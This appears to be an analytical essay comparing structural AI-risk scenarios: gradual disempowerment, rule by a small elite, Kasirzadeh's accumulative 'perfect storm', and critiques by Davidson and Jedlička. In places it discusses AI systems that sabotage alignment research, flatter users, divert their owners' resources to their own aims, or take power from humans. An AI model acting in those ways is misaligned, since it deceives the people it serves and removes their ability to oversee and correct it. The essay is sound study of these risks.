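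A future in which people live well but decide nothing important is harder to judge. A critic could use the comparison with the aristocracy against the argument here, since the aristocrats' loss of power came with gains for nearly everyone else and few people now regret it. If AI systems turn out to have interests, a world that served both those interests and human ones might be better than one in which people kept all the power. Wiblin put a version of this to Duvenaud, who replied that it would be a happy coincidence if giving up control turned out to be the best way to get a good future.

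Duvenaud thinks a good future probably does hand most decisions to AI, as long as people would approve of how things were going if asked. He fears that competition will decide the outcome instead, and that it will favour beings that value growth for its own sake over anything as idiosyncratic as children's laughter or the family farm. He believes that what is good depends on what people value. A critic who believes in moral facts independent of human opinion could reply that wiser minds might get closer to those facts. Duvenaud answers that competition would not select minds for caring about moral truth either. His answer applies on both views of morality, so the disagreement depends on whether competition would decide which values survive.

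### Aligned systems and the proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues state that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud gives online video as an example. Many viewers regret watching clickbait and many creators know they are making it, but creators who switch to something better lose their audience. Giving each creator an obedient AI system would not change the reward for clickbait. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI that was fully on their side, since it could help them organise an effective protest. Officials might have the full version and everyone else a restricted one. Even so, he calls well-aligned AI advice the biggest reason for hope.

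The remedies in the paper fall into four groups:

- **Measurement.** Researchers would track how much of the economy, culture and government AI carries out, so that people could notice the shift before it went too far.
- **Limits on AI influence.** Governments could require human oversight of important decisions, restrict what AI systems may do on their own, and tax the income from AI to support people.
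- **Stronger human influence.** Democracies could become faster and more responsive, developers could make AI decisions easier to understand, and people could have AI delegates that faithfully represent their interests.
- **Alignment of whole societies.** Researchers would study how to keep a civilisation of people and AI systems serving human interests, drawing on fields such as ecology and institutional economics.

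The authors say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Several of the measures also have to be adopted early. The position paper on token taxes, which would charge for the units of text that AI models process, recommends that governments pass such laws while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. A country that limits AI alone may also fall behind its rivals. Duvenaud concludes that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, which he also finds frightening because a bad global arrangement could be as hard to escape as the competition it replaced.

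## Whether gradual disempowerment needs misaligned AI

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if every AI system did what its designers intended. Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to stage coups, disagrees. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with their paper, he says he has not heard a version of the argument that works without misaligned AI, disempowers all humans instead of concentrating power among some of them, and is about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or a coup that uses AI.

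If the AI systems are misaligned, Davidson thinks competition mainly explains why people rely on them anyway. The 2021 dispute over the production web reached the same conclusion. If the systems are aligned, he expects the people who own them and run the state to keep their power while everyone else loses theirs. He grants that there are coherent stories in which alignment succeeds and all humans still lose out. He guesses that this outcome is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment, but he gives no calculation.

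David Krueger, a co-author of the paper, replied that the third condition sets the bar too high, because a risk only has to be plausible enough to be worth considering. If misaligned AI had a 10% chance of taking over, for example, Davidson's ratio would imply a 1% chance of total disempowerment with aligned AI. Davidson accepted the point and qualified his wording.

### How long half-aligned AI could last

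Davidson finds the gradual disempowerment argument most distinctive when AI systems do not seek power but persistently fail to serve people well. He doubts this would last, because millions of systems, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, could work on alignment during the years that disempowerment would take. If they were aligned well enough to make some progress, each improvement would make the next one easier. If they made no progress, they might be deliberately sabotaging the work, in which case the argument would again depend on AI seeking power.

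He allows for one case in between, in which the systems care only about scoring well on the task in front of them, and so neither help people solve alignment nor try to stop them. He thinks people would probably notice this but might not manage to fix it.

His reasoning depends on someone assigning those millions of systems to alignment research instead of products. It is strongest for a single developer with a comfortable lead and weaker for firms that expect to lose customers during the delay.

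Davidson also thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. A coup or an AI takeover might leave no time to respond, whereas a slow process would give people time to understand it, with AI systems to help them. Duvenaud disagrees about the timing, arguing in Wiblin's highlights of their interview that institutions for forecasting and coordination need to improve before people lose their practical power. He also thinks a failure of alignment may well cut the slow process short. He estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, from any cause and not only gradual disempowerment.

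### Who receives the income

Davidson expects that if people own the machines and so receive the income, AI advisers will invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, their owners could make more copies until competition pushed wages down to running costs, leaving the systems nothing to save. If that failed, governments could tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

Kulveit answered that property and taxation both depend on the state, so people would have to rely on the state more than they do now. Davidson asked why, since property already depends on it completely. Duvenaud replied by comparing a worker with a pensioner. A worker who loses her savings can earn more money, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. The comparison shows that a failure by the state would do more damage once nobody could earn a living, but not that the state would be more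 likely to fail.

The defence based on low AI wages is weaker. Successful companies today earn more than their costs and reinvest the difference despite competition, and AI-run organisations might do the same. Taxing them could also be hard, because an organisation made of machines can present its own consumption as a business expense. Davidson found this an interesting way for the economy to tilt towards what AI systems prefer. But an AI system that spends its owner's money on itself is not doing what the owner wants, unless the owner agreed to it.

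Duvenaud's comparison with English landowners is relevant to whether owners keep up economically when nobody takes their property. He told 80,000 Hours that, as far as he understood, the landowners ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. He also reminded Davidson that the law at the time of their exchange kept most people in the United States and Canada from investing in the leading AI companies, no matter how good their advisers were.

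A commenter replied that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they would not help AI overtake people who have equally good advisers. Davidson agreed, and concluded that the rules favour the people who are allowed to invest. The history of the landowners is consistent with this, since the new fortunes went to other people.

### Who shapes what people want

Davidson thinks people will keep control of culture as long as they have most of the money, because they are its customers. He also expects some correction over time, because people who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

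Kulveit thinks this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely forms them. Whoever produces most of the culture therefore greatly influences what people demand. His example is the anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan, that often influence right-wing discussion on American Twitter. He says they affect what Elon Musk thinks, though Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them.

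Davidson answers that people will still control this influence because they will own the AI systems that produce the culture. Duvenaud responds with his example of clickbait. The owners may be shareholders in a company that competes for attention, and none of them has to want the result.

One commenter was more hopeful about competition between messages. French aristocrats read Voltaire, though his ideas threatened their position, partly because few writers on their own side were as witty. AI would end that shortage of talent, so even if groups that favoured human control paid for only 1% of AI-made content, their content might be about as engaging as the rest, and people could choose the message they preferred.

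In the interview, Duvenaud accepts that there would be a market for human-friendly culture as long as people had money, but he expects it to be a tiny part of a much larger and faster exchange among machines, which he fears could overrun it. He also expects culture to become a way of taking control from people. If human votes or vetoes still mattered, anyone who wanted a different outcome would have a strong reason to build AI that changed voters' minds. He cites the protests that followed OpenAI's attempt to retire its model GPT-4o in 2025, when users were so intensely attached to the model that the company could not ignore them. He admits that this was not disempowerment, because people asked for something and got it. But it shows that people may campaign for resources to go to AI without any AI system planning it.

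### Whether leaders are really in charge

Davidson's main question is how, concretely, the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies would end up powerless. He expects a few countries and companies to lead in AI, with perhaps dozens of people controlling them. Like Shulman in 2021, he thinks that if alignment were solved, truthful advisers would warn these people where competition was heading. The leaders would also meet one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain than in a single encounter.

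Kulveit doubts that such people control their institutions to begin with. He thinks leaders often serve the organisations they nominally run, and he expects AI systems in those organisations to serve the organisation's interests too. He uses the British Crown as an example. The government still acts in the king's name, and its tax authority descends from bodies that began collecting customs in about the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in these taxes and could spend the revenue, but the present king has almost none.

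Davidson asked why officials who saw this coming would not change the AI system's goals. He said that a system serving the state should pursue the state's formal aims, which include protecting its people. Kulveit thinks the choice is between two bad outcomes. If government AI serves the state in general, human officials end up approving decisions they do not make. If it serves a particular president, a republic turns into a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

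The dictatorship would be a concentration of power, as Davidson predicts. The other outcome requires an institution whose aims differ from both what its leaders want and its official purpose. For example, a finance ministry might train its AI systems to raise revenue because it has always rewarded revenue, even though no minister cares about revenue above all else. But as long as ministers could retrain the systems, they would not have permanently lost control.

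A commenter objected that kings lost their power through force or the fear of it, not gradually and quietly. Charles I of England fought Parliament and was executed. James II later lost his throne to rulers who accepted tighter limits, and a revolution ended British rule in the American colonies. After the French executed Louis XVI, British monarchs had good reason to give up their remaining power peacefully. On this reading, the closest parallel would be AI systems seizing some countries by force while the others surrendered, which is the older picture of an AI takeover. The commenter granted that some kings and aristocrats also gave up power because writers had convinced them.

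The objection weakens the Crown as evidence for a peaceful loss of power. The king's power also passed to other people, who wanted it and had soldiers and taxes to back them. The comparison would support total disempowerment only if something other than a human had ended up with the power. The Crown is more useful for illustrating what a powerless ruler looks like. The October 2026 paper *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence.

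Even leaders with real control might fail to coordinate. Krueger imagines someone who accepts a bargain to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over and does as it pleases. Others then have to accept similar bargains or fall behind, even if they care about the distant future. He adds that the parties to a deal to stop would argue over how to divide the gains, with no obviously right answer. Duvenaud's examples of such failures are the First World War, which people could see coming, and companies that become more bureaucratic although everybody knows how it happens. Davidson replies that if alignment were solved, Krueger's leaders could hand over to AI that represented their interests. Krueger says that his story does not involve misalignment, because circumstances can force people to trade long-term goals for short-term ones.

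### Two meanings of "solved"

Much of this disagreement comes from what the two sides mean by alignment. Kulveit uses what he considers a common meaning, in which an aligned AI system "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with such AI, without a few people ending up in power. He agrees that it could not happen if "aligned" meant something much stronger, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want if it knew more and had thought longer.

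When Davidson argues that aligned AI would save people, he often assumes systems that tell them the truth and represent their interests. A company could build a companion chatbot that flatters its users to keep them subscribed. The chatbot is aligned by Kulveit's definition, since it does what the developer wants, but it does not give its users the protection Davidson has in mind. If presidents and chief executives relied on similar advisers, nobody would warn them about what competition was doing to them, and Davidson's argument about informed leaders would fail. Kulveit can therefore be right that disempowerment is possible with aligned AI, even if Davidson is right that it requires AI that fails the people it affects.

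Intent alignment, meaning that an AI tries to do what its operator wants, does not settle whether gradual disempowerment needs misaligned AI either, because the answer depends on who counts as the operator. A chatbot may be aligned with the company that deploys it but not with the customer. It could even be aligned with a customer who wants flattery and still leave that customer worse off.

Davidson accepted that the definitions differ, but still disagreed about the size of the risk. If AI resolved conflicts between the things its developers want about as well as a fairly competent person would, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* asked whether the paper claims that people would not get AI aligned to them, even if it were technically possible and cost nothing extra, or that such AI would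 not be enough even if everyone had it. Duvenaud makes both claims in the interview. He expects governments to restrict what citizens' AI may do, and he thinks well-advised people may still fail to coordinate.

### What caution would cost

Krueger's main objection is that companies could know how to align AI and still deploy something else, because he expects the safest systems to perform much worse than the alternatives. He also fears that people will deliberately build power-seeking systems and hand power to them, even if they know how to avoid it. He adds that an argument relying on misalignment assumes very little, since he thinks today's systems are already misaligned.

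Krueger illustrated the competitive pressure with two teams of people and AI systems that compete for a week, after which only the more powerful team survives. One team asks its AI for as much power as possible, while the other adds the condition that its people stay in charge. He predicted that the first team would win but that its people would lose control.

Another participant in that discussion questioned why only one team could survive. If alignment were solved, the careful team's AI could also pursue power at full speed, while letting people eventually decide how to use the resources. Physically protecting those people would take very little. The participant thought the real disagreement was over whether caution required a one-time sacrifice, as he expected, or an indefinite series of them, as Krueger did.

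Suppose an automated economy doubles every year. A group that pauses for one month to get alignment right, and then grows as fast as its rivals, ends up with about 94% of what it would have had, and the gap never widens. Another group grows at nine-tenths of its rivals' rate because it always has to supervise its machines. By the time the rivals have grown 10,000-fold, its wealth relative to theirs is down to

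10,000^0.9 / 10,000 ≈ 0.40

of where it began. After growth of 100 million-fold it is about 0.16. A permanent cost eventually leaves the careful group with almost nothing, however small the cost is, though taxes or an agreement could prevent this.

Krueger argues that trusting even a perfectly aligned system without strong evidence would be irresponsible, and he expects good evidence to remain very expensive. Companies that skip the checks would then outcompete those that don't. The reply depends on AI making those checks cheap, which is possible, but solving alignment alone wouldn't guarantee it.

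### Davidson's strongest versions

Davidson also tried to build the best case for total disempowerment. In his first version, about 20 leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete, and hundreds of other firms adapt AI for particular customers. The systems do not seek power, but they pursue some worthless aims of their own. Deploying them still brings a large advantage, and people adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, for instance that AI has a right to spend resources as it likes, or that nobody needs to care about events 20 years away. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that return a tiny amount of value and direct more than 99% to the systems' own ends.

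He gives several reasons why the leaders might not stop this. There are hundreds of leaders, and they do not expect to die. They may refuse to deal with rivals they consider wicked. Countries might also be unable to check each other's AI. To be sure nothing was hidden, one country's system would have to inspect the other's training data and code. The other country would fear that the inspector was a spy, so each system would have to be verified before it could verify the other.

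Davidson found the story coherent but thought such large cultural changes unlikely. Culture often changes because older generations die, and he did not expect that to drive change here. One of the paper's authors replied that old people usually lose influence well before they die, once they lose their jobs and contacts, and that the paper predicts the same for almost everyone.

The other version assumes that people have solved the technical problem of alignment but do not use the solution. Customers prefer AI that agrees with them, and governments want AI that makes their policies look justified. A company stops offering truthful AI and does not want to admit this even internally, so its own owners and staff lose access to honest advice. Some people still seek the truth, but they control less than 1% of the world's wealth, and others take their warnings as attacks.

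Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still did not think the risk was large. AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check it, and that honesty may carry over to other subjects. Staff would have strong reasons to want accurate advice, and a company could use truthful systems internally even if it did not sell them. This is plausible for factual questions whose answers can be checked quickly. It is less reassuring for questions about how AI will affect society decades later, because nobody can check those answers in time.

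Davidson also asked why the economy, culture and state should make one another worse, given that they start in reasonable shape and could support one another. Jedlička made a related criticism in a 2026 paper, calling scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues' technologically deterministic because they give too little weight to how people interpret a technology and choose to use it. He compares expectations about AI with a bank run, in which customers' belief that a bank will fail makes it fail. People who expect to lose control may organise to keep it, but people who think the loss is inevitable may hand it over sooner, so the direction of the feedback remains an open question for both sides.

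### Rule by a few people

Davidson's objections are weakest against the version in which most people lose power and a few keep it. Drago and Laine (2025) describe how this could happen in *The Intelligence Curse*. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that AI able to replace workers would remove the financial reason to invest in ordinary people. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse for their citizens than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine expect the powerful to remain human "at least for a while".

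Drago and Laine compare two oil states, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014 both earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to threats to the regime, arguing that rulers who fear revolt build welfare states and others have little reason to. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from an AI-powered government, which could detect most threats early and use cheap armed drones against an uprising. They conclude that a country probably has to be a democracy already to escape the curse.

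Davidson accepts this as a real risk, distinct from a coup. Nobody has to plan it, because the elite only has to let markets and competition run. He thinks coups are more worrying because they would concentrate power further. Competition between the surviving rulers might also affect how they treat everyone else. Duvenaud describes a workshop paper arguing that rivalry between states limits what they can spend on their citizens. Another researcher responded with a model in which two powers reach a stable balance and both still spend heavily on welfare. People could therefore be better off under two dominant powers than under many, though both results are theoretical.

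Duvenaud does not think it matters much whether a human or an AI is in charge, and he would be very frightened of a human dictator who did not need any citizens. The two could be equally bad for someone with no vote, job or means of protest.

A small group of people who took control might still value things that most humans value, and could change its mind or share power later, while an AI system with worthless aims might do neither. But if the rulers were cruel, or if AI let them and their chosen successors rule forever, the loss could still be permanent and drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Humanity would not have lost control to machines, since some humans would still have it. Better alignment would not prevent this outcome, because it would give the rulers AI soldiers and officials that never refuse an order.

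## Kasirzadeh's accumulative existential risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a scenario in which many familiar kinds of harm from AI together weaken society until one further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In the production web and gradual disempowerment accounts, by contrast, society keeps running while people lose control of it.

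### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture of AI catastrophe the decisive hypothesis. In this picture, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently cuts short humanity's potential. Her main example is the paperclip maximiser, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It kills people because they might switch it off and their bodies can be turned into more paperclips. She points out that Toby Ord, whose definition of existential catastrophe she uses, also thinks of a catastrophe as "a single decisive event".

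Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller disruptions build up and interact, gradually weakening society's resilience until a trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines resilience as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Kasirzadeh compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor, and to the build-up of nuclear weapons, where each addition slightly raises the danger of war.

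Kasirzadeh also aims to connect the debates about AI's social harms and its existential risks. In a 2023 interview, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that his worries differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a critic of AI's social harms, because hers were not "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, enough of those social harms could add up to an existential catastrophe.

The contrast between decisive and accumulative risk combines a difference in speed with a difference in cause, which do not always go together. Carlsmith's misaligned systems could take power over many years, while a flash war could be over within an hour without any system seeking power. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, distinguishes the two kinds of risk by who is in control. She attributes decisive risks to agents with centralised control over the means of destruction, as in nuclear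 war. Her model of an accumulative risk is a financial crisis, which no single bank is powerful enough to cause.

### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the perfect storm. In this scenario, AI assistants, AI agents and internet-connected household devices run much of daily life.

The first harm is manipulation. Assistants and recommendation systems adapt their messages to each person's reactions, and forged videos are so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible. The second is insecurity. Criminals hijack smart mirrors and refrigerators and link them into networks that can attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and people can no longer tell a friend's genuine messages from fakes.

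Meanwhile, democracies have adopted the kind of mass surveillance once associated with authoritarian states. People censor themselves because someone might be watching, and they trust their institutions less. The economy is unstable too. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a basic income has fallen short because companies resist the taxes that would pay for it. The richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technologies and currencies. The last harm is the infringement of rights through routine privacy breaches and discriminatory profiling.

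Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, which Kasirzadeh calls the tipping point. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have made people distrust one another, so it is harder to restore order. AI errors that used to be minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

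The insecure devices, fragile markets and distrust each have a clear role in this sequence, but surveillance and lost rights contribute little to it. Those two matter more earlier in the paper, where Kasirzadeh describes a loop in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, until democratic institutions weaken.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a similar argument into three claims: that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these harms will interact and so do much more damage together than separately, and that the combined damage will be enough for an existential catastrophe. He rules out the usual takeover story by assuming that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to engage with it, and that nobody builds an insatiable agent like the paperclip maximiser.

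The first claim needs little argument. Bales mentions the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost the British health service £92 million, and AI could make such attacks more frequent. The perfect storm scenario offers plausible mechanisms for the second. The third is much harder to support, and Bales says only that it is plausible enough to explore, just as NASA studies how a mission might fail without arguing that it will. He also deliberately leaves out ways AI might help, for instance by strengthening cyber defence more than attack. That is reasonable when looking for possible failures, but it cannot show how likely they are.

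Evidence that small effects of AI accumulate comes mostly from individual people. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply may be sympathetic and harmless, but the series makes it harder for the person to consider other explanations. They cite research in which social media users who received approval for expressing moral outrage went on to express more of it, but also a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with higher well-being for some and lower for others. They do not claim that repeated use is harmful in general, or that its harms are as severe as existential ones. Their "accumulative risk" is therefore a much weaker idea than Kasirzadeh's, although it has the same name.

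### Where the threshold lies

Kasirzadeh leaves it to later work to estimate how much disruption a society could take. That work could draw on past cases, expert judgement and continuous monitoring. A simple model can still show how such a threshold behaves.

Suppose that a society has a recovery capacity of 100. It recovers fully from any shock smaller than its capacity and never recovers from a larger one. From time to time it suffers an ordinary shock of size 20, and each shock destroys a tenth of whatever capacity remains. After n shocks the capacity is

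100 × 0.9^n

The society recovers from the first 16 shocks. By then its capacity has fallen to about 18.5, so the 17th shock destroys it, though it is no bigger than the first. The society could survive a shock of size 50, which could represent the attack on the grids, at the beginning, but not after only seven ordinary shocks. The threshold therefore depends on both the size of the next shock and the damage already done.

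Someone looking only at outcomes would see 16 complete recoveries and might conclude that the society was robust. Vredenburgh finds this pattern in banking. Over decades of deregulation, banks cut their cash reserves. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures did not prompt stricter rules, and the system looked sound until reserves fell too low to protect it. She concludes that a warning accident is less likely to prompt action against accumulative risk than against decisive risk. She proposes developing an equivalent of the stress tests that central banks now use to see how banks would cope with a sudden shock.

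She also explains why regulators might let the damage build up. Under the precautionary principle, they should avoid policies that carry a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. Any single use of AI adds very little risk and often brings a benefit, so a regulator who judges uses one at a time will keep approving them. A regulator who applied the same principle to all the uses together would have reason to be cautious, but the principle doesn't specify whether to assess them separately or together.

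Kasirzadeh's model assumes that a large enough shock is fatal, and this is the least supported part of her argument. She answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when it turned a regional health crisis into a global one. This explains why a collapse would spread, but a global collapse could still be temporary, and the world economy recovered from the pandemic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the failure of recovery as a separate step that requires its own argument. It also notes that recovery would not have to restore today's institutions or technologies, only enough capacity for a viable human future. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with war and global dysfunction, which she thinks could lead to irreversible collapse, but she does not explain why the survivors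 could not rebuild over the following centuries.

### How it differs from gradual disempowerment

In the gradual disempowerment argument, the danger is that institutions keep working but no longer need people. Kasirzadeh's scenario also includes mass unemployment, but only as one of several sources of instability. Even if everyone still had a job, criminals could attack the grid, and forged news could stop people from agreeing on how to respond.

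Much of the damage in the perfect storm scenario comes from people misusing AI that works as they intend, and much of the rest comes from companies and governments using it for profit or control. Making AI obedient would not prevent a cyberattack that its operator ordered. The people in charge may also keep their authority over AI systems until the blackout and then be unable to do anything useful with it.

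The remedies differ too. Spare capacity, manual controls and isolated backup systems would help a society survive a blackout but would do little for workers who had lost their bargaining power. A country that kept people in every important job could still suffer a blackout. The two processes might also make each other worse, since a society that had handed its essential work to machines would have fewer people able to do it by hand when the machines stopped.

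### Jedlička's missing mechanisms

Jedlička's August 2026 paper criticises both Kasirzadeh's account and the gradual disempowerment argument on the grounds that neither includes anything that would hold the danger back. He attributes this gap to their reliance on systems theory, which is good at showing how the parts of a society affect one another but explains less about groups that fight over the result.

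The first mechanism he says is missing is interpretation. People respond to what they think AI is doing, so blaming it for job losses caused by bad management still has political effects. When enough people share an interpretation, they may organise around it. He expects a clash over the industry between two camps, which he calls "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals". He notes that many of the workers AI displaces are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than workers displaced by earlier automation.

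Institutions may also send countries down different paths. Britain settled a dispute over railway track width by law in 1846, while in the United States the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty others. Decisions about AI, such as whether companies publish their models for anyone to run, could similarly set a course that is hard to reverse.

Jedlička adds two psychological mechanisms. The first is attachment. In a 2026 study, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and took comfort from them while their mothers were away. The second is reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened. An AI system that acted as a caregiver could lead some people to defend it and others to oppose it.

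Jedlička uses these mechanisms to develop the idea of a social singularity. The technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold, such as explosive growth in machine intelligence, beyond which technology would transform society. A social singularity is a break in social life caused by people expecting that threshold. It goes beyond protest or slow regulation, and comes when people's responses to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect the AI that companies and governments build. It could come before any technical breakthrough and even prevent one, so forecasting the technological singularity might stop it from happening.

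### What survives organised resistance

Jedlička overstates his case against Kasirzadeh. Her diagram of accumulative risk shows partial recoveries between disruptions. She also says that society's capacity to correct itself shrinks as the damage mounts, which presupposes that it has such a capacity. But she doesn't say what the correction consists of or how strong it is. In her "perfect storm" scenario, nobody wins a strike, repeals a surveillance law or disconnects a vulnerable grid. Crowds protest only after the blackout, and their protests add to the disorder.

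This omission makes a large difference to the model. Suppose that after each shock people restore a share of the missing capacity. The table shows how many ordinary shocks it takes before one more, or one large shock of size 50, would be fatal.

| Share of missing capacity restored after each shock | Ordinary shock becomes fatal | Large shock becomes fatal |
|---|---|---|
| None | after 16 | after 7 |
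| 5% | never | after 10 |
| 10% | never | never |
| 10% at first, then a tenth less each time | after 24 | after 10 |

Modest but steady repair prevents the collapse. With 10% restored each time, the capacity never falls below about 53. The numbers are invented, but the result supports Jedlička's main point that an account without resisting feedback cannot show that collapse is likely.

The last row represents the best reply available to both accounts, which is that the same process also weakens people's ability to resist. Kulveit and colleagues can point to the lost leverage of workers and soldiers. Kasirzadeh could argue that surveillance and self-censorship make it harder to organise, that forged evidence makes it harder to agree on what has happened, and that distrust makes people unwilling to follow anyone who proposes a remedy. In the model, resistance that starts strong and then fades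 postpones collapse by only eight ordinary shocks.

Neither account offers evidence on how fast people would lose their means of resistance. Deliberate efforts to build resilience, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or planning responses to cyberattacks, are the closest match to the repair in the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested.

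Resistance can also do damage. One of Jedlička's examples is the printing press, which spread the ideas of the Reformation and plausibly contributed to a long series of European conflicts, including the Thirty Years' War. Those conflicts mobilised people but did not produce stability. A struggle between AI-loyalists and radicals could be one more shock in Kasirzadeh's account, or even the trigger. His critique therefore does little to undermine her central claim that a weakened society is vulnerable to a blow it could once have absorbed. It is more damaging to her assumption that the harm would build up everywhere at once, because countries with different rules and systems would be weakened to different degrees.

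Open conflict weakens the gradual disempowerment argument more, because that argument depends on people never regaining the influence they lose. The claim that people lose bargaining power when machines replace them still stands, but showing that the loss would be global and permanent would also require showing that resistance would fail everywhere, including in countries that had kept people in important jobs.

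Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed. He accepts that some futures may end in disempowerment much as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently. He also warns that the survival of past societies is weak evidence, because only survivors can look back on earlier dangers. He gives reasons to expect a wider range of futures but does not estimate how likely any of them is.

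The idea of a social singularity matters most for timing, because people who act on what they expect don't have to wait for an accident. Banking is a discouraging precedent, since regulators adopted stress tests widely only after a crisis. With AI, however, public warnings have come well before any catastrophe. But Li and colleagues argue that vivid disasters attract more attention than harms that build up without any single incident. A public that mobilised against a machine takeover might still overlook the slow weakening of its power grids and of its trust in the news.

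## What the cases remove and what they keep

The production web, the flash war, gradual disempowerment and the perfect storm each leave out part of the power-seeking argument, though not always the same part. In the table below, rule by a few people has its own row because Davidson expects gradual disempowerment to end that way if the AI systems are aligned.

| Case | What is misaligned | Does any AI system seek power? | Would intent alignment prevent it? | Who holds power at the end | Main remedy |
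|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking argument | AI systems' goals | Yes | Yes, if it covered every system and lasted | AI systems | Align systems, or limit their abilities and uses |
| Production web (2021) | The companies' software, and so the companies | Openly in the fastest version, arguably in the others | Probably | Automated companies | Less competitive pressure, oversight of the whole automated economy, and alignment |
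| Flash war | Nothing; a warning system fails | No | No | Nobody | Arms control and fewer automatic commitments |
| Gradual disempowerment | Economy, culture and state | Not necessarily | Disputed | Institutions that people no longer steer | Limits on AI influence, stronger human influence, alignment of whole societies |
| Rule by a few people | The rulers' interests | No | No, it would help the rulers | A small human elite | Democratic institutions that predate full automation |
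| Perfect storm | Some users' aims and many institutions' incentives | No | Mostly not | Nobody | Monitoring across sectors, and capacity to recover |

The remedies barely overlap. A nuclear weapons treaty would not help a worker replaced by a machine, and a well-aligned adviser would not repair a faulty radar. Kasirzadeh accepts that different dangers need different institutions. She recommends central control, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, to guard against a single superintelligence. She wants many bodies to guard against harms that build up, each watching one sector and sharing what it finds, as financial regulators do when they track risk across banks. She would run both arrangements together.

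### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that a scenario involves "no misaligned agent" may be making any of three claims:

- no AI system seeks power over people;
- no AI system departs from its operator's wishes;
- no agent of any kind, human or artificial, is at fault.

An AI system can gather power obediently, because its operator told it to, and it can disobey without ever seeking power, for example by wasting its owner's money on aims of its own. Carlsmith writes about power-seeking in particular, not misalignment more broadly, so a scenario can fall outside his argument even though its AI systems have the wrong goals.

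The 2021 production web does not clearly support any of the three claims. Critch says at the start of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that no single source of human or automated agency causes the extinction. That claim is weaker because it allows many agents to share the blame. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, commented as tkgilbert that "agent-agnostic" applies where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain events better than particular agents do. On this reading, an analyst would ask whether the market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators before asking what any one firm did. All the firms might still be misaligned, but it would matter little which of them acted first.

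An example that Critch borrows shows how easily the claims are confused. In 2020 the research group AI Impacts described a man named Bob who makes a choice with his AI that gives Bob a great business, gives the AI the future, and leaves everyone else worse off. Critch presents this as a case of aligned AI, since the system does what its user wants. But in the passage he quotes, AI Impacts calls the AI misaligned and Bob a misuser, and says the outcome required both misalignment and misuse.

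The flash war supports the two claims about AI systems much better. A warning system that misreads a signal does not want anything and is not disobeying anyone. It is harder to say that no agent is at fault, because a government that tied total retaliation to the signal may have been reckless. Its defenders could answer that it had no safer way to deter an armed rival, and whether they are right would depend on the case. In the cases of rule by a few people and the perfect storm, the machines can also be obedient, but the people who neglect their fellow citizens or attack power grids are clearly at fault.

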